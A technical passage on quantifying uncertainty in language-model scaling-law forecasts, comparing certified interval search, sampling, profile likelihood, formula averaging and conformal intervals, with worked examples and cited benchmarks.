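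Mlodozeniec and Frei adapted this method to cover the fit region of a scaling law. Their cover contains every fit within ε/2 of the minimum and no fit more than ε above it. For a synthetic ladder with three parameters and a very loose tolerance, 2,695 boxes were enough, and the calculation took 11 milliseconds. Tight tolerances require far more computation because the algorithm has to resolve the region's entire boundary. A developer who wants one forecast doesn't need most of that boundary, and ranking boxes by forecast concentrates the work near the points with the highest and lowest forecasts.

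*Interval Constraint Propagation with Application to Bounded-Error Estimation* (Jaulin, 2000) found a similar saving on a problem close to a scaling law. The model was a sum of two exponentials with four parameters, fitted to ten measurements. The two penalty terms of the Chinchilla formula also take this form when every run uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters, because a power law is an exponential in the logarithm of scale. On a personal computer of the time, the original SIVIA took 8 minutes to cover the feasible region, while an algorithm that looked only for the smallest and largest value of each parameter took less than 8 seconds. For one amplitude, the faster algorithm showed that the smallest value was between 17.05 and 17.2 and the largest between 26.8 and 27.

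Part of the speed came from shrinking boxes without splitting them. If the smallest run's loss is between 2.99 and 3.01 and E is between 2.10 and 2.20, then A has to be between 0.79 and 0.91. This works well when each measurement has its own error limit. A scaling-law tolerance applies to the average misfit, so one run can fit badly if the others fit well, and each run alone rules out far fewer parameter values.

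The amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Dividing every side of the search domain into 100 pieces gives a million boxes for a three-parameter law and ten billion for the five-parameter Chinchilla formula. Branch and bound avoids most of them by discarding large boxes early, but in the worst case, halving the slack η multiplies the work by 8 with three parameters and by 32 with five. The tolerance ε doesn't affect this worst-case bound directly, but η has to be small compared with ε, or the certified limits will apply to a much larger fit region than the one of interest.

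For the four real ladders, Mlodozeniec and Frei could certify the minimum fitting loss but not the envelopes, because certifying those at such tight tolerances exceeded their compute budget. The 14-fold to 146-fold differences therefore come from local search and have no certified upper limit. Mlodozeniec and Frei suggest better splitting rules, tighter bounds and parallel computation to make certification faster.

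A different fitting loss can also make the search easier. With squared error on the raw losses, fixing the two exponents reduces the rest of the Chinchilla fit to linear regression with non-negative E, A and B. Czech and colleagues use this to search over two parameters instead of five. This method doesn't directly apply to the Huber penalty on log losses, which extrapolates better in the informal experience of Mlodozeniec and Frei.

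### The search domain and the tolerance

A certificate applies only within the ranges the analyst declared at the start. For the synthetic ladder, these ranges capped E at 1.1 times the smallest measured loss, the excess loss at the smallest scale at 1.3 times the largest measured loss, and α at 0.71. The cap on α was 1.5 times the steeper of the two true exponents, which an analyst with real data wouldn't know.

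The parameter ranges don't affect the envelope if the fit region lies well inside them. If the region reaches the edge of a range, the envelope depends partly on where the analyst set that edge. An analyst can check for this by looking at the parameters of the two extreme fits. If a parameter sits at the edge of its range, the next step is to widen the range and repeat the search, unless the edge has a physical meaning, like E = 0.

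The tolerance is a choice too. Unlike a threshold from profile likelihood, 1% of the minimum fitting loss does not correspond to a confidence level. The tolerance also shrinks as the formula fits the ladder more closely. In the three-run ladder, the minimum is zero, so a tolerance of 1% would admit only the best fit and give an envelope of zero width, however noisy the losses were.

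## Random sampling and directed search compared

Directed search finds the highest and lowest forecasts that the fit region permits, even if they come from unusual parameters. Random sampling shows how the forecasts spread out if the parameters, or the measurement errors, follow a stated distribution. A developer needs directed search to check whether a loss of 2.15 is compatible with the ladder, but estimating the probability of a loss above 2.15 requires random sampling and a distribution the developer is willing to defend.

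It is tempting to take the highest and lowest of a set of draws as bounds, but these answer neither question well.

### The highest of many draws

Suppose again that each loss in the three-run ladder could be off by up to 0.01. Directed search gives a range of 1.967 to 2.163. Now draw the three errors independently and uniformly between −0.01 and 0.01, and calculate the forecast at s = 5 each time. In the linear approximation, the highest possible forecast is 0.0964 above the best fit, and it occurs only when all three errors take their most damaging values. Let u₀, u₁ and u₂ be the distances of the errors from those values. A draw falls within the last tenth of the way to the top if

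1.18·u₀ + 4.32·u₁ + 4.14·u₂ ≤ 0.00964

This condition cuts a small pyramid off one corner of the cube of possible errors. The pyramid's volume is

0.00964³ / (6 × 1.18 × 4.32 × 4.14) ≈ 7.1 × 10⁻⁹

and the cube's is 0.02³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶, so about 1 draw in 1,100 falls there. (With the exact forecast formula, the top is somewhat easier to reach and the bottom somewhat harder.) The volume shrinks with the cube of the distance, so getting ten times closer to the top takes 1,000 times as many draws.

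If the errors are Gaussian instead, forecasts have no upper limit, so the highest one keeps rising with the number of draws. The table gives the median highest forecast, again in the linear approximation, where the limit for uniform errors is 2.174.

| Draws | Uniform errors up to 0.01 | Gaussian errors, standard deviation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.155 | 2.228 |
| 1,000 | 2.165 | 2.273 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.173 | 2.373 |

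Percentiles don't have this problem, because more draws make them more precise. The central 95% of forecasts from uniform errors runs from about 2.01 to 2.14, which is 70% of the permitted range. That interval is right if the errors are uniform and independent, but if the developer knows only that no error exceeds 0.01, only the full range is safe.

### Why draws rarely reach the ends

With 1,000 draws the shortfall in the example is only 0.009, but it grows quickly with the number of parameters. Take a fit region that is an ellipsoid in d dimensions and a forecast that is linear in the parameters. Stretching and rotating the coordinates turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius 1, in which the forecast depends on a single coordinate x. The lowest forecast is at x = −1 and the highest at x = 1. All the points with a given x form a slice, which is a ball of d − 1 dimensions with radius √(1−x²).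 Its volume is proportional to the radius to the power d − 1, so for uniform draws the density of x is proportional to

(1 − x²)^((d−1)/2)

With three parameters the density is ¾(1 − x²), and integrating it from 0.9 to 1 shows that 0.7% of draws pass 90% of the extreme. With five parameters the density is (15/16)(1 − x²)², and the share drops to 0.12%. For a law with 14 coefficients, like the one Chen and colleagues fitted, it is about 1 draw in 2.3 million. The three-parameter share is larger than the 1 in 1,100 above because an ellipsoid has rounded ends, while a cube narrows to a point at its corners.

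These figures count only draws already inside the region, and most draws miss a thin region altogether. Uniform draws from the earlier box of parameter ranges landed in the three-run ladder's joint 95% region about once in 12,000 attempts. If that region were an ellipsoid, getting one draw in the last tenth would take about 1.7 million attempts. Varying one or two parameters while holding the rest fixed doesn't help either. In the Hessian approximation, E and A have a correlation of −0.995, so E can move only a tenth as far with A fixed as it can when A adjusts.

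Curvature makes the problem worse for samplers that rely on the Hessian. The curve with the lowest forecast within the 95% threshold for noise of 0.01 has a true deviance of 3.84, but the Hessian's quadratic formula gives about 35. Fewer than one in a million draws from the Hessian's Gaussian lie that far from the centre in any direction. Weighting the draws by their likelihood can't fix this, because there are no draws near that point. An optimizer can reach the point by following the boundary of the region.

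### When the two agree

Sampling and search give nearly the same answer when the forecast is close to linear across the fit region, the errors are Gaussian and the prior is nearly flat there. The posterior for the forecast is then normal, with the delta method's mean and variance, so its central 95% interval matches the delta-method interval. The pointwise profile interval matches it too. This agreement doesn't depend on the number of parameters. The sampler only has to estimate the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, and one draw in 40 lies beyond each.

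With noise of 0.002 in the three-run ladder, the Hessian, profile and posterior intervals all run from about 2.05 to 2.10. With noise of 0.01, the profile interval (1.938 to 2.182) still nearly matches the interval from refits to perturbed losses. The posterior interval is about 0.01 lower than the refit interval if the prior is flat on E, A and q, and about 0.002 higher if the prior is flat on E, log A and α. The choice of coordinates for the flat prior makes little difference here, but its effect grows with the square of the noise.

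The posterior interval agrees only with the pointwise interval. A search over the joint region gives a wider range, and a search with an arbitrary tolerance, such as 1% of the fitting loss, could give a range of any width relative to the posterior interval.

### Implausible corners and missed basins

Each end of a search range comes from a single curve, which may be implausible. The forecast of 2.163 is correct only if the measured losses of the smallest and largest runs are exactly 0.01 too low and that of the middle run is exactly 0.01 too high. If the errors came mostly from a validation text that all the runs share, they would have the same sign and move the forecast by only 0.01. The search does not account for such shared errors unless the analyst builds them into the fitting loss. The result also depends on the tolerance, and a local search may stop before it reaches the true end of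 the range.

Van Mourik and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction uncertainty assessment of a systems biology model requires a sample*, argue that a confidence region is not enough for judging predictions, because in a nonlinear model, parameters well inside the region can give a very unusual prediction. They also fitted a two-parameter model of a gene that regulates itself to ten noisy measurements, then used 1,000 posterior draws to predict the protein's concentration over time from different starting points. Their measure of uncertainty, for which values below 1 mean a tight prediction, was 0.02 for a very high starting concentration and 18 for a low one. Increasing the external signal sevenfold reduced the uncertainty for the low starting concentration to 1.5. In six published models, the uncertainty of different predictions from the same fit varied by two to four orders of magnitude.

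There is good reason to assess every forecast separately, and both random sampling and directed search do so, but only a sample can be reused. Once the draws exist, each new forecast takes one evaluation of the formula per draw, whereas a search has to start again. A team that wants the loss at 50 target scales and several ratios of tokens to parameters may therefore prefer a sample, which also gives probabilities that a search can't.

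Kreutz and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that confidence regions can have such complex shapes that it is very difficult or even impossible to sample them well enough for prediction intervals. A Markov chain that starts in one group of good fits may never reach another if poor fits separate them. A bootstrap can also miss a group if every refit starts from the original best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei found two near-optimal fits on their synthetic ladder from different starting points, and an analyst who used only one start could have missed one of them.

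*Structured methods for parameter inference and uncertainty quantification for mechanistic models* (2024) reports that in earlier studies of biochemical and heart-cell models, chains failed to converge when the data couldn't determine the parameters. *Ten quick tips to get you started with Bayesian statistics* (2025) adds that a high correlation between the draws of two parameters can be another warning sign of this problem. But a chain that has settled in one basin can still show no warning signs.

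### Benchmarks from systems biology

Villaverde, Raimúndez and colleagues (2022) compared these methods directly in *Assessment of Prediction Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Systems Biology*. They tested four methods on data simulated from four models, so they knew the true values. The smallest model describes a chemical reaction of α-pinene. The others describe signalling inside cells, and their data included only some of the quantities to be predicted.

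The methods were Hessian-type error bars, Markov chain Monte Carlo, prediction profiles and an ensemble. The team built the ensemble from parameter sets that the optimizer had visited and that passed a likelihood threshold. Each table cell gives the computing time in hours, then a score for how well the estimated uncertainty tracked the actual error, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Parameters | Predictions | Hessian | Sampling | Profiles | Ensemble |
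|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-pinene | 5 | 45 | 0.03; 0.81 | 0.2; 0.82 | 0.05; 0.70 | 0.18; 0.84 |
| EGF | 48 | 336 | 3; 0.49 | 150; 0.77 | 1,350; 0.57 | 15; 0.88 |
| JAK/STAT | 27 | 3,200 | 20; 0.76 | 100; 0.87 | 1,350; 0.37 | 25; 0.82 |
| Insulin | 383 | 10,920 | 30; 0.73 | 710; 0.74 | none finished | 150; 0.86 |

The profile calculations reached the 1,350-hour limit on the three larger models. They finished 35% of the predictions for EGF and 2% for JAK/STAT, so their scores for those models cover a different set of predictions from the other methods' scores. Villaverde and colleagues conclude that profiles have a rigorous statistical basis but require too much computation for large models. They recommend the Hessian method only when the other methods would take too much computation, and place sampling and ensembles between profiles and the Hessian method.

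The score is a correlation, so it doesn't measure whether the intervals are wide enough. It would be the same if every interval were ten times narrower. On the larger models, the intervals often missed the true values. Sampling had the best score on JAK/STAT, but its predictions there were visibly shifted from the truth, probably because the chain had not covered the posterior properly. The ensemble scored best on the other three models, but its members are just the parameter sets the optimizer happened to visit. Villaverde and colleagues describe the ensemble's range as an inner approximation of the profile interval, so it tends to understate the uncertainty.

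Computing times also depend on the software and hardware. In *A Comparison of Methods for Quantifying Prediction Uncertainty in Systems Biology* (Villaverde, Raimúndez and colleagues, 2019), sampling the JAK/STAT model took 350 hours instead of 100. That study tested three of the four methods on two of the models, and found that the intervals for the larger model often did not contain the true values.

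The ranking by computing time doesn't carry over to scaling laws. Profiles took about 11 hours per finished prediction on EGF and about 21 on JAK/STAT, because every step of every refit required solving a system of differential equations. A scaling law is a short formula, and the developer may want only one forecast from it. The α-pinene model is the closest match, with five parameters like the Chinchilla formula, and profiles for all 45 of its predictions took a quarter of the time that sampling did.

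Profiling each prediction separately can take too much computation. *Data-driven prediction of COVID-19 cases in Germany for decision making* (2022) instead profiles the parameters and takes the range of predictions from all the acceptable curves this finds. In the three-run ladder, profiling E alone gives forecasts from about 1.94 to 2.18, almost the full interval, because E dominates the forecast. *Making Predictions Using Poorly Identified Mathematical Models* (2024) does something similar with two parameters at a time, refitting the third. Both methods can miss part of the range, but with an exact optimizer they can't overstate it.

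### Using each method to check the other

Search and sampling fail in different ways, so an analyst can use each to check the other. *Validation-based model selection for 13C metabolic flux analysis with uncertain measurement errors* (2022) used both on models of cell metabolism, with prediction profiles as the main method and Markov chain Monte Carlo as the second. For a scaling law, the procedure could go as follows:

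1. Choose an error model, and take the noise level from repeated runs if possible. Use the same error model for the search threshold and for the likelihood in the sample.
2. Search for the highest and lowest forecasts within the pointwise threshold, from many starting points.
3. Run several Markov chains, starting one at the best fit and one at each of the two extreme fits. Record the forecast and the deviance of every draw.
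4. Look for draws that are within the threshold but have forecasts outside the search range. Even one proves that the search stopped too early, so restart it from that draw. (Draws with a deviance above the threshold may lie outside the range without anything being wrong.)
5. Compare the chains. If those that started at the extreme fits settle into a different distribution from the others, the sample isn't ready to use.
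6. Count the share of draws beyond each end of the search range. In the near-linear case it is about 2.5% on each side.
7. Examine the two extreme curves, including their residuals and any parameter at the edge of its range. Then repeat the comparison with another reasonable prior.

A share far below 2.5% in step 6 means that the end of the range comes from parameters with little posterior weight. The cause may be the prior or a narrow corner of the region, and changing the prior helps to show which. A share far above 2.5% means that the prior or the curvature of the region puts extra weight on forecasts beyond that end, so the search range alone would understate the uncertainty. With 1,000 independent draws, the standard error of a 2.5% share is about half a percentage point, so small differences can't be distinguished from sampling noise.

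In the three-run ladder with noise of 0.01 and a flat prior on E, A and q, roughly 4% of the draws fall below 1.938 and 2% above 2.182. Neither end depends on a rare curve, so the developer can use 1.94 to 2.18 as an approximate 95% interval. If almost no draws fell beyond either end, it would be better to report the percentiles as the likely range and the search result, along with its tolerance, as the outer limits consistent with the ladder.

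## When the curve is wrong: tests on larger runs

The interval of 1.94 to 2.18 is valid only if the loss follows a constant plus a power law all the way to the target scale. Hessian error bars, random draws, profile likelihood and directed search all calculate forecasts from this formula and assume that some parameter set θ₀ reproduces the true curve. An interval has 95% coverage if it contains the forecast from θ₀ in 95% of ladders.

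If θ₀ doesn't exist, better data can make the interval worse. Suppose that the excess loss in the three-run ladder falls by 40% per decade up to the largest run, as in the fit, but only by 30% per decade after that. The true loss at s = 5 is then

2 + 0.36 × 0.7³ = 2.123

The interval contains this value when the noise is 0.01, but when the noise is 0.002, the interval shrinks to about 2.05–2.10 and excludes it. Repeating the three runs would narrow the interval further around 2.078, which is the wrong answer. The problem doesn't show up in the residuals either, because the curve changes beyond the last run.

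### A certified band that misses the true curve

The change of slope can also lie inside the ladder. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated their ten synthetic losses from a power law with a kink:

L = 2.4721·(C / 1.691×10¹⁸)^(−0.4739) up to 1.691×10¹⁸ FLOPs

L = 2.4721·(C / 1.691×10¹⁸)^(−0.3310) above it

At 3×10²³ FLOPs, 300 times the compute of the largest run, their certified band lies entirely above the true loss. The ratio in the brackets is about 177,400, which gives 0.0183 when raised to the power −0.3310, so the true loss is 2.4721 × 0.0183 ≈ 0.045. The band runs from 0.120 to 0.239, or 2.7 to 5.3 times the true loss. The true curve reaches 0.120 at about 1.6×10²² FLOPs, a nineteenth of the compute.

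The certificate still holds, since it covers only curves of the fitted form. The band is too high because that form has only one exponent, so it can match a decline that becomes less steep on logarithmic axes only by adding a floor. A floor of 0.1 is a third of the true loss of 0.299 at the largest run, but more than twice the true loss at the target.

An analyst who had measured the noise with repeated runs would have had reason to doubt the curve, because the best fit missed by 6% on average. Noise alone would produce an average miss of 1.6%, with a standard error of only about 0.4 percentage points for ten runs. Without repeats, the analyst might accept 6% as the noise level. The residuals could still reveal the problem, since a smooth curve tends to pass above the runs near a kink and below the runs on either side of it, but this pattern is easy to overlook with ten noisy runs.

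Leaving out the smallest runs is a more sensitive check. If the ten runs are evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis, seven of them lie above the kink, where the formula is exactly right with E = 0. For those seven runs and 2% noise, a straight-line approximation gives a typical 95% range of roughly 0.04 to 0.09, which contains the true loss. If the forecast falls this much when three small runs are left out, that is a sign that the formula is wrong. Using fewer runs makes the forecast somewhat less precise, and the check can't detect a kink beyond the largest run.

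### Testing whether size and data act separately

The Chinchilla formula is additive, which means that it has one term for model size, another for data, and no interaction between them. Four runs are enough to test this without fitting anything. Train two model sizes, N₁ < N₂, on two amounts of data, D₁ < D₂, and calculate

I = L(N₂, D₂) − L(N₂, D₁) − L(N₁, D₂) + L(N₁, D₁)

I is zero in any additive formula, whatever the shapes of the two terms. If the noise is independent across runs, with standard deviation σ in each, I has standard deviation 2σ.

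*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the continuous version of this quantity, the mixed derivative of the loss, from 404 public training runs. It was nonzero throughout the grid and mostly negative, so increasing model size and data together usually lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. The runs come from *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which also found that the benefit of more data depends on model size.

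Each paper proposes a formula with an interaction. Videau and colleagues add a single exponent k to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + (A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β))^k

At k = 1 this is the additive formula, and with k between 0 and 1 the mixed derivative is negative. The formula of Li, Zheng and colleagues, called Farseer, is

L = U(N) + B(N)·D^(−A(N))

where U, B and A are all functions of model size, each of the form exp(a·N^γ + b) with its own constants. Loss still falls as a power of the data, but both the coefficient and the exponent change with the size of the model. Farseer has nine parameters, compared with six for the coupled formula and five for Chinchilla.

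### Held-out errors of the rival formulas

Videau and colleagues fitted all three formulas to the Farseer runs and to 134 runs of their own, called SK-Grid. They repeated the fits using only the edges of each grid where either the model or the dataset is small. These runs used about a tenth of the Farseer grid's compute and a fifth of SK-Grid's. The table gives average percentage errors, first on held-out runs within the range of the fit and then on runs beyond it in both model size and dataset size.

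| Fitted runs | Additive | Farseer | Coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer grid, full | 0.77; 2.46 | 1.73; 2.43 | 0.41; 2.31 |
| Farseer grid, edges | 2.51; 9.82 | 1.81; 2.37 | 0.85; 1.51 |
| SK-Grid, full | 0.81; 5.17 | 1.66; 3.98 | 0.33; 0.70 |
| SK-Grid, edges | 2.19; 14.63 | 0.82; 4.64 | 0.33; 1.15 |

The coupled formula has the lowest error in every row, but its advantage at the far end of the full Farseer grid is negligible. The far tests are small, with seven runs for the Farseer grid and three for SK-Grid. The SK-Grid test runs used about ten times the compute of the largest run in the grid. In the last row, the coefficient A reached the fitting program's upper limit for both the additive and the coupled formula, so some of the 14.63% may come from that limit.

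The spread between refits can be small even when the formula is wrong, as the additive fit to the full SK-Grid shows. Its R² within the range was 0.992. Across five refits to different subsets of the runs, the average far error was 5.17%, with a standard deviation of only 0.28 percentage points. If each refit left out a fifth of the runs, that standard deviation should be doubled for the reasons given earlier, but the error is still about nine times as large.

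Comparing fits to different parts of a ladder gives a better warning that the formula is wrong, and it doesn't require a larger run. A correct formula should give compatible parameters whichever runs it is fitted to. On the Farseer grid, the additive formula estimated E at 0.45 from the full grid and 0.59 from the edges, each with a spread of 0.01 between refits. The coupled formula gave 0.03 and 0.05, which agree within their spread.

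These estimates of E also depend heavily on the formula. On the full SK-Grid, E is 1.75 in the additive fit and 1.14 in the coupled one, so the two forecasts must differ by about 0.6 at a large enough scale. Videau and colleagues explain that E trades off against k. With a smaller k, the excess loss falls more slowly, so the fit attributes more of the observed loss to the excess and less to the floor, E. None of the runs is near the floor, so the data can't show how much of the loss is permanent.

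The ranking of the formulas is not settled either. Li, Zheng and colleagues tested Farseer on six larger or off-grid runs, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters, and reported an average error of 0.50%, against 2.68% for Chinchilla. In the later comparison, Chinchilla's far error on the same project's runs was similar, at 2.46%, but Farseer's was 2.43%. Videau and colleagues used a different fitting procedure from the original. They also tried the original and found no significant improvement except for larger amounts of data, where it matched the coupled formula. The fitted runs also differed between the two tests, so it is hard to tell how much of the discrepancy comes from the formula and how much from the optimizer.

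The interaction is weak on other data. For the 245 digitised Chinchilla runs, k was 0.77. The coupled formula had a slightly higher error than the additive one for larger models (1.28% against 1.16%) and a slightly lower error for more data (0.51% against 0.63%). Videau and colleagues suggest that differences in tuning explain part of the variation between datasets. If so, some of the apparent interaction comes from the training recipe, and a developer who changes the recipe for the large run can't rely on the fitted k.

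A simpler formula may be enough for a developer who has already chosen a ratio of tokens to parameters. Videau and colleagues divided the Farseer runs into 14 groups by this ratio and held out the eight most expensive runs in each. At 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, a separate power law in compute for each ratio had an average error of 0.77%, compared with 0.88% for the coupled formula, 1.20% for Farseer and 3.47% for the additive formula. The separate power laws can't be used to compare ratios, though, and the best ratio depends heavily on which of the other formulas is used. At 2×10²⁵ FLOPs, it is about 380 tokens per parameter in the additive fit to the Farseer runs, but 20 to 40 in the coupled fit. Li, Zheng and colleagues concluded from their own formula that the best ratio rises with compute, but in the coupled fit to runs from the same project, it falls.

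A well-constrained formula can still be the wrong one. The formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* has four parameters and no floor:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

In one complete set of fits by Kricheli and colleagues, it had the lowest condition number of the three formulas in N and D that they compared. Yet they attribute its poor forecasts to bias. A Hessian error bar would reward this formula for its stable parameters and miss the bias entirely. (The optimizer may share the blame, since in 183 of 900 fits it left N_c and D_c almost exactly at their starting values.)

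Other candidates include the noisy quadratic system and broken power laws. The noisy quadratic system's paper reported that the Chinchilla formula missed by around 9% on larger runs. Broken power laws have different exponents on either side of one or more breaks, and one would have fitted the synthetic ladder with the kink. But if a break lies beyond the largest run, the ladder contains no information about the new exponent, so the analyst has to decide how much the exponent may change.

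### Combining forecasts from several formulas

An analyst who can't choose between formulas can calculate an interval for each and report a combined interval, from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end. If one of the formulas is right and its interval has 95% coverage, the combined interval has at least 95% coverage. The analyst can still use the directed search by running it once per formula.

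The three-run ladder fits more than one formula perfectly. Consider

L = E + A/(1 + b·s)

in which the excess loss falls more and more slowly with each decade. The three losses give b = 1/3, A = 1.6 and E = 1.4, and putting s = 0, 1 and 2 into the formula returns exactly 3.00, 2.60 and 2.36. The forecast at s = 5 is 1.4 + 1.6/(8/3) = 2.00, compared with 2.078 from the power law. The floors differ much more, at 1.4 and 2.0.

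A weighted mix is the alternative to a union. Let formula m have weight w_m, forecast μ_m and variance σ_m², with weights that add up to 1, and let μ̄ be the weighted mean of the forecasts. The variance of the mix is

Σ w_m·σ_m² + Σ w_m·(μ_m − μ̄)²

The left-hand sum is the average uncertainty within each formula, and the right-hand sum comes from their disagreement. With equal weights and delta-method intervals, the two formulas give these 95% ranges for the three-run ladder:

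| Noise | Power law | Rival formula | Union | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.96–2.20 | 1.89–2.11 | 1.89–2.20 | 1.91–2.18 |
| 0.002 | 2.05–2.10 | 1.98–2.02 | 1.98–2.10 | 1.98–2.10 |

At the higher noise level, adding the rival formula widens the range only modestly. At the lower level, the two formulas' intervals don't overlap, and most of the combined range's width comes from the disagreement between the formulas. Repeating the same runs wouldn't reduce that disagreement. A run at s = 3 might, because the formulas predict losses of 2.216 and 2.200 there, but only if the noise were closer to 0.002 than to 0.01.

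The weights are hard to justify. Both formulas fit the three runs exactly, so the fit doesn't favor either. In larger ladders, a good fit within the range doesn't reliably predict accuracy beyond it, as the additive formula's R² of 0.992 on SK-Grid shows. Errors on the largest runs, when those runs are held out of the fit, are a better basis for weights. A formula that clearly misses the runs should get no weight. For the three-run ladder with noise of 0.01, a power law without a floor forecasts 1.63 at s = 5, but its deviance is about 25, so including it would widen the union for no good reason.

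The union can also include a break just after the largest run. If the fraction of excess loss that remains after each decade can change there by up to 0.1 in either direction, applying that change to the lowest and highest curves from the profile likelihood widens the range from 1.94–2.18 to at least 1.86–2.20. Most of the widening is downward because the curves with low floors have more excess loss left to remove. The wider range is only as reliable as the choice of 0.1, which is a judgement.

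### What an accurate forecast shows about the width of an interval

Tests on much larger runs check the formula directly. According to Marin Community, the Delphi suite has held-out runs at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs, with several random seeds. The forecast that came within 0.2% was for 10²³ FLOPs, about 300 times the compute of the largest fitted run.

Forecasts across this large a gap in compute had worked before at a smaller scale. In 2024, researchers with a set of 104 models predicted the losses of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens and a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens, each from experiments that used 300 times less compute. Each predicted run used less than a tenth as much compute as Delphi's largest run.

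Delphi was also one of the four ladders for which Mlodozeniec and Frei found wide bands. Its accurate forecast is compatible with a wide band, because the band is the range of forecasts consistent with the runs, and one of those forecasts can be almost exactly right.

One successful forecast only weakly constrains a developer's error bar. If forecast errors are normal with a mean of zero, a single miss of 0.2% gives a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation of 0.09% to 6.4%. A method whose errors have a standard deviation of 2% would miss by 0.2% or less about 8% of the time. The Delphi result is therefore evidence that the forecasts are accurate, but it can't reliably distinguish an error bar of 0.5% from one of 3%. The other held-out runs add less evidence than the same number of independent tests would, because their forecasts all come from the same fitted law and would share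 its errors. Extra seeds at one scale measure the scatter between runs but provide little information about the curve.

Marin registered the Delphi forecast in advance, so nobody could adjust the formula after seeing the result. The team later did the same for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the model had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and that the registered loss was 2.252. According to a summary of the post, the run beat the forecast. A lower loss than expected is still a forecast error, and without a registered interval there is no agreed standard for judging whether the error was surprisingly large.

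Registering intervals would also make it possible to measure their coverage, but this takes many tests. If n independent intervals all contain their results, the 95% lower confidence limit on their coverage is 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 5% after one success, 65% after seven, and 95% after 59. Few developers will train 59 frontier-scale models from separate ladders, so evidence about coverage has to come mainly from simulations and smaller runs.

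### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the errors of past predictions, without assuming that the formula is right or that errors are normal. The split version works as follows for a scaling law:

1. Fit the law to some of the runs, and set n others aside for calibration.
2. Calculate a score for each calibration run, such as the absolute gap between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses.
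3. For 90% coverage, take the score that ranks 0.9·(n + 1) from the bottom, rounded up. Call it h.
4. Multiply and divide the forecast for the new run by e^h to get the ends of the interval.

If the new run's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, it is no larger than h at least 90% of the time. A 90% interval requires at least nine calibration runs, and a 95% interval requires at least 19.

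In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi tested conformal intervals on simulated data that resemble the Pythia language models. At scales beyond the calibration range, nominal 95% intervals from ordinary least squares had joint coverage of 61%. The conformal intervals, with a target of 90%, reached 89.7%.

If the 61% joint coverage means how often the intervals contain the results at all the held-out scales at once, correct 95% intervals would also score below 95%. With ten scales and independent errors, they would contain all ten results only 60% of the time. Errors from a shared fitted curve are correlated, which makes the expected shortfall smaller, so the right benchmark for the 61% depends on the number of scales and the correlation.

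Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also argue that least-squares intervals have too little coverage whenever the extrapolation distance exceeds the scale of the training residuals. This can't be true of every least-squares interval. If a straight-line model is correct and its errors are independent, normal and equal in size, the standard prediction interval widens enough with distance to keep its coverage. Undercoverage must come from a wrong formula, dependent or unequal errors, or an interval for the curve that leaves out the scatter of a new run.

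### Whether small and large runs are exchangeable

The counting argument requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new run's score with any calibration score leaves the scores' joint distribution unchanged. Randomly dividing one ladder into fitted and calibration runs makes the scores within it roughly exchangeable. This does not extend to the target run, which the developer chose because it is larger than all the others. Exchangeability is an assumption about how the runs are distributed, although Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe their guarantee as free of distributional assumptions.

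In the synthetic ladder with the kink, an interval based on scores from within the ladder would miss the true loss by a wide margin. The average score within the ladder is about 0.06. At the target, every near-optimal fit has a score of at least ln(0.120/0.045), or 0.98, which is 16 times as large.

The held-out errors from Videau and colleagues allow a rough test on real models. On the full SK-Grid, the additive formula's error averaged 0.81% on runs within its range. If those errors are roughly normal or Laplace, 90% of them are below about 1.7% to 1.9%, so a 90% conformal interval would extend that far on each side. The error on the far runs averaged 5.17%, about three times that distance. With the coupled formula, the interval would extend about 0.7% on each side, but the error on the far runs averaged 0.70%, so the interval would probably exclude a good share of them. A better formula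 brings small and large runs closer to exchangeability but doesn't guarantee it.

Even if the formula is correct, the scores aren't exchangeable, because errors in the fitted parameters affect predictions more the further they extrapolate, as in the three-run ladder. The simulated coverage of 89.7% therefore applies to ladders that resemble the simulation. It can't show that real losses keep the same error distribution at a scale nobody has reached.

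Statisticians can correct conformal intervals for a known shift between calibration and target cases by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the target. This correction fails when the target is larger than every run in the ladder, because no calibration run has the target's scale.

A developer can come closer to exchangeability by calibrating on forecasts over a similar distance. For a target at ten times the largest run, this means repeatedly cutting the ladder short, fitting the smaller runs and recording the error at ten times the cutoff. The resulting scores aren't independent, because they share many runs, but they do reflect how error grows with distance. The ladder's range limits the distances a developer can test this way. Delphi's fitted runs span a factor of only 111 in compute, so no test within that ladder can reproduce a 300-fold extrapolation.

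For such distances, each calibration case would have to be a whole project with its own ladder, a much larger run and a forecast made by the same method. Exchangeability between projects is easier to defend if they use similar recipes and extrapolate equally far, but a 90% interval would require at least nine such projects.
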